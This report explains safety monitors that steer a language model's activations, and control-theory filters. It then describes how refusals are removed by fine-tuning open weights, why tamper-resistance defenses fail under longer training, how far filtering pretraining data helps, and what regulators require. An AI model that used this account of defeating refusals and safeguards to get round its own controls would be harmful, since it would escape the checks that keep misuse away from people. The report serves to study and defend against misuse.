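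*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis to language models using a four-step method.

1. **Track a state.** After each token, the monitor reads the activation z at layer 20 for the latest token.
2. **Define failure.** A separate classifier, which its developers trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive. The safety score is 0.5 minus this probability, so a score of zero or less counts as failure.
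3. **Learn to predict the worst point.** A small neural network estimates V(z), the lowest safety score that the answer will reach from this token onward.
4. **Correct if necessary.** While V(z) stays above a threshold, the software does nothing. Otherwise, it tries random additions to the activation, up to a set length, and keeps the one with the highest estimated V.

Suppose the safety scores at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. V is then −0.2 at the first three tokens and 0.1 at the last. The network learns these values by working backward, because V at each token is the smaller of the current score and V at the next token. (Karnik and Bansal also use a discount factor of 0.99.) A simpler version that learns only to predict the final score would have a target of 0.1 at every token, so it would miss the offensive passage in the middle.

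Karnik and Bansal compute V for the model's own greedy decoding, so their monitor estimates what happens if nobody intervenes. A backward reachable tube, in the strict sense, contains only states from which failure is unavoidable. A car heading for a wall will hit it if the driver never brakes, but the driver may still have time to stop. An alarm therefore predicts an offensive answer without showing that the answer is unavoidable.

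### How well the monitor and the correction work

On Llama2-7b, the backward-working version flagged 98.5% of unsafe answers and passed 75.0% of safe ones. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Across five models, the backward-working version first flagged an unsafe answer 7 to 12 tokens in on average, earlier than the simpler version.

These rates would still produce many false alarms. About 14% of Llama2-7b's answers to the main test set were unsafe, so out of 1,000 answers, the backward-working monitor would correctly flag about 139 and wrongly flag about 215. If only 1% of answers were unsafe, about 96% of the alarms would be false. An operator could tolerate so many false alarms if each one triggers a mild correction, but probably not if it stops the answer.

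The next table shows how often correction made an answer safe, counting only prompts that led to unsafe answers without correction. Karnik and Bansal compared their method with two earlier ones. SAP, by Chen and colleagues, represents safe activations as a region with flat sides and moves activations into it. RE-Control, by Kong and colleagues, also learns a value function and adjusts activations along its gradient.

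| Model | SAP | RE-Control | Karnik and Bansal, backward-working version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% |

The new method clearly did best, but the size of its lead is uncertain. As monitors on Llama2-7b, SAP flagged almost every answer and RE-Control flagged almost none, which suggests that neither was working properly in this setup. Karnik and Bansal also chose the settings for their own method and RE-Control on the main test set, then included that set in the results. They didn't use the other two test sets to choose settings.

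Some corrected answers were safe but made little sense. In one example, Llama2-7b continued an unfinished question with text about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". The size of the additions may be part of the reason. Karnik and Bansal describe their corrections as minimal, but their rule selects the addition with the best score, not the shortest one that works. For Qwen2-1.5B, the addition could have a length of up to 100, while the longest activation they measured at that layer was 80.

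### Why a learned estimate is not a guarantee

With the exact V, an alarm would always be right about what greedy decoding leads to, but the network only approximates V. If its error never exceeded 0.1, an estimate above 0.1 would still guarantee that the classifier's score stays out of the failure range. Nobody has proved such a limit for this network, and testing can only show that large errors are rare on text similar to the test examples.

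The correction step makes the network's errors more likely to affect the result. It keeps the highest-scoring of many candidate additions, which favors those that the network scores too high. The network also learned from activations in unsteered answers, so it may be least accurate on the altered activations it has to score. After correction, between 15% and 46% of the answers in the table were still unsafe, depending on the model.

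The state is also incomplete, because the monitor receives one activation from one layer, while the model's next token depends on the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In principle, that activation almost surely identifies the whole text, by the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. But a small network may not be able to use the tiny differences that distinguish one text from another. With sampling, the same state can also lead to both safe and unsafe answers.

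Even a perfect V would cover only the harms the classifier detects. The same classifier was used to define failure in training and to evaluate the results, so both miss any harm it does not detect. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm, and that misinformation and encouragement of self-harm would need other classifiers.

### Other safety filters from control theory

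Some filters check each step instead of predicting the whole answer. Karnik and Bansal cite work by Miyaoka and Inoue that uses a control barrier function to restrict the next token. In general, a barrier function h is positive in safe states, and the filter allows only steps that keep h at or above a fixed fraction of its current value. If h is 0.8 and the fraction is one half, the next step can lower h no further than 0.4. The allowed decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative as long as some permitted step always exists.

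If h is a classifier's score for the text so far, software can calculate it for each candidate token instead of relying on a learned forecast. This allows a guarantee about the score but requires running the classifier many times per token. The filter may also reach a point where it blocks every sensible next token, which a forecast could have helped it avoid.

The layer-by-layer feedback method that Skifstad and colleagues published in 2026 is a later example of control during generation. Their error bound covers how closely activations follow the target. It does not show that an activation at the target always produces harmless text, which they could check only by testing.

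## What reachability results imply for misuse

The monitors and filters in the previous section work only while whoever runs the model keeps them on. Someone planning misuse may only be able to send text, may also have access to a company's fine-tuning service, or may have the weights.

| What the person can change | Reachable outputs | What limits the budget | Safeguards that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
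| Text only | Those that some prompt produces and the provider's filters let through | Skill, and the number of attempts before the provider reacts | Refusals, filters, monitoring, closing accounts |
| Text and a provider's fine-tuning service | Those of any copy that the provider agrees to train and host | Training data, fees and the provider's checks | Filters, monitoring, closing accounts, tests of the trained copy |
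| The weights | Those of any prompt, activation change or weight change | Hardware, data and expertise | Mainly the absence of knowledge from the model |

### Text only

A provider can withhold dangerous text that its model can write. If a filter checks every answer, the user can reach only outputs that some prompt produces and the filter passes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, expect such filters to make attacks succeed much less often but not stop them all.

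The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They note that this may be practical against a private copy of some software, but would probably deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. A provider that watches for suspicious requests creates a similar difficulty. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success is 97.5% over 367 attempts, but only 18% if the provider closes the account after 20.

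Providers can also limit who can send text to a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities and offered it only to selected security partners in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

These safeguards lose value as open-weight models catch up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that Z.ai's earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cyber tasks. Someone blocked by a provider may therefore need to wait only a few months for a similar model that nobody supervises.

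### A provider's fine-tuning service

With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies training examples and the provider trains and hosts a copy of the model. The customer can choose to leave the model unchanged, so they can reach every output that text alone can reach, plus any that the permitted training adds. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) places the risk between that of text-only access and that of public weights. The company's service, Tinker, lets customers choose the data, the loss function and the training loop, but the company keeps the weights, so it can monitor use, maintain its safeguards and cut customers off.

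Checking the training data isn't enough. *TamperBench* cites studies in which people wrote training data that passed a provider's checks and still made the model behave harmfully, and others in which entirely harmless data weakened the model's refusals. A provider therefore also needs to test the trained copy before the customer can use it. Some defenses are possible only when the provider controls what the customer does, because they alter the training process or repair the model afterwards.

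### Why refusals give way once the weights are public

A refusal depends on the model's particular weights and often on software around the model. A user who can only send text has to find a prompt that gets past both, but someone with the weights can run the model without the software and train the refusals away. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 against prompt attacks and found that it may be more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI adds that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist prompt attacks.

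Refusal training tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place, as did several unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its scores on general benchmarks.

*TamperBench* tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specifically hardened. It tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. The worst attack brought every model above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests.

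The computing cost can be small. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, on models with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Attacking larger models costs more. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company's 975-billion-parameter open-weight model needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory just to run in compressed form. That means four to eight of the largest chips, too many for a home computer but available on a rented server.

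### Defenses that fail under longer training

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen such defenses into two groups. Some try to stop harmful training from working, and the rest try to make it ruin the model's general ability. All of them rely on limited assumptions about the attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The defender has to choose these assumptions before release, and the attacker can then train for longer.

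To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran the same harmful fine-tuning at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the final harmfulness scores of all six defended models were within 0.013 of the undefended model's score.

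However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability, which is a partial success for the defense. The attack was deliberately simple, so someone who adapted the data or the training method to a particular defense might do better.

Earlier claims of robustness have failed in similar ways. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and colleagues overturned published conclusions about two defenses by changing details such as the random seed or the learning-rate schedule. One was tamper attack resistance, the defense that held up best in Che and colleagues' tests. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, developers across the field often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

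### A willing answer and a useful one

A harmfulness score can rise because a model has stopped refusing, even if its answers are wrong. When *TamperBench* removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some attacks produced models that complied readily but were probably too incapable to give practical help. Whether a model complies and whether its answer is correct are different readouts, so they have different reachable sets.

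OpenAI measured both before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with three open-weight models and OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

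Removing refusals had a large effect in biology. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat an expert baseline of about 20%. But the fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organization, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

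On the hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused a problem, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Training on 264 competition puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and misuse of tools.

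Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risks. They didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and they didn't restore the material OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so a determined attacker might get further than they did. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, could add up to a serious risk.

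The result applies to a 2025 model, and open-weight models have improved a lot since. In July 2026, US and British government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, didn't achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat. The test results are weaker evidence about what fine-tuning could add.

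### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, instead of training it not to use that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of those in a final training stage. This filtering had no visible effect on the models' abilities outside biology.

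The filtered models were tested for the missing knowledge on a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Models can often guess the right option from its wording, so the test excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a version where the model judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

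They concede that 10,000 steps isn't much of an obstacle, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain. The harmless questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. It is unknown how good that material would have to be for an attack to work.

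O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A model trained on filtered data answered them well when the prompt included the abstract, largely closing the gap with the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

How much data a developer removes probably matters. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were no lower than they expected from its general ability. Half of a large dataset may still be enough to learn from.

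### Does filtering shrink the reachable set?

These results suggest an argument that filtering training data shrinks the set of outputs a person can reach, while refusal training mostly makes outputs harder to reach. An attacker needs only a small change to release an answer that a refusal-trained model still contains, but has to supply the answer if filtering kept it out of the model.

The argument fails if the budget is unlimited, because someone with enough data and computing power can teach a model whatever the filter removed. Under a limited budget, refusal training and data filtering both shrink the set of reachable outputs, but by very different amounts. A few hundred training steps usually defeat refusals, whereas filtering remained effective for thousands of steps in the filtered models. Defeating refusals only elicits an ability the model already has, while defeating filtering requires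 teaching the model that ability.

Suppose an attacker has to supply a model with 1,000 missing facts of 50 bits each. At roughly 3 bits per token of ordinary prose, that takes at least 17,000 tokens, which many models can read in a single prompt. An attacker who has the right documents may therefore not need to fine-tune, so filtering helps most when the attacker lacks them. O'Brien and colleagues add that if the attacker can find the documents with a search engine, they could read them without the model, so the model adds little. That is less reassuring if the attacker needs a model to explain the documents.

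Changes to pretraining may make a capability harder to restore than filtering the data alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to predict such text worse. At a billion parameters, bringing this model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical text as it took for a model trained with filtering alone. Medicine is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a billion parameters is small, though the trade-off between resistance and lost general ability improved as the models grew.

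The most serious objection concerns capable models. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed, and that the boundary between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too unclear for a filter to separate them. Experiments on the models in *Deep Ignorance* can't settle this, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one once it passed 50% on the standard version of the biology test, and none of the models is competitive with other open models of its size.

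Filtering also works better for facts than for skills or attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which require no rare knowledge. Hacking may also be hard to filter out, since gpt-oss failed at it mostly for lack of general competence, which developers want to improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Moonshot promotes the model for coding, so the important question is whether any reduction in hacking skill survives fine-tuning.

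Filters also remove material that doctors, biologists and security staff need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes that the developer train the material back in for some users, which would take fairly few resources for the developer but still a lot for an attacker. *Position* (2026) argues that the same filters let governments or companies suppress information they dislike. If they filter public datasets, the gaps can spread to other developers' models without those developers knowing.

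Even measuring the benefit of filtering training data is expensive, because it requires a comparison with an unfiltered model. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Later researchers improved some of the missing abilities by fine-tuning. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so we can't tell how much of the gap the fine-tuning closed.

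### What developers and regulators require

When anyone can download a model's weights, people will also run modified versions, which a test of the released version doesn't cover. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release, and that they also consider steering, pruning, merging with other models and several other changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

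Thinking Machines Lab also studied Inkling's worst-case abilities by fine-tuning it before its release in July 2026. The lab tested versions with suppressed refusals and gave four outside organizations early access. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Like OpenAI's conclusion, this one is relative to existing models, so it becomes easier to reach each time another developer releases a stronger open-weight model.

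Outside review can improve these tests, within limits. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, although METR counted eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would have rated the model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned model came to them. The review also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

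In the European Union, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under this chapter, providers should match the methods that realistic misusers could use to draw abilities out of a model, such as fine-tuning. They should also use independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The law firm BCLP notes that providers must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market.

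The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists refusal training and phased access among the Code of Practice's suggested safeguards. Phased access starts with registered users and widens if monitoring goes well. A provider can reverse each phase until it publishes the weights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must guard a model against theft and unauthorized access only until they release its weights publicly or retire it.
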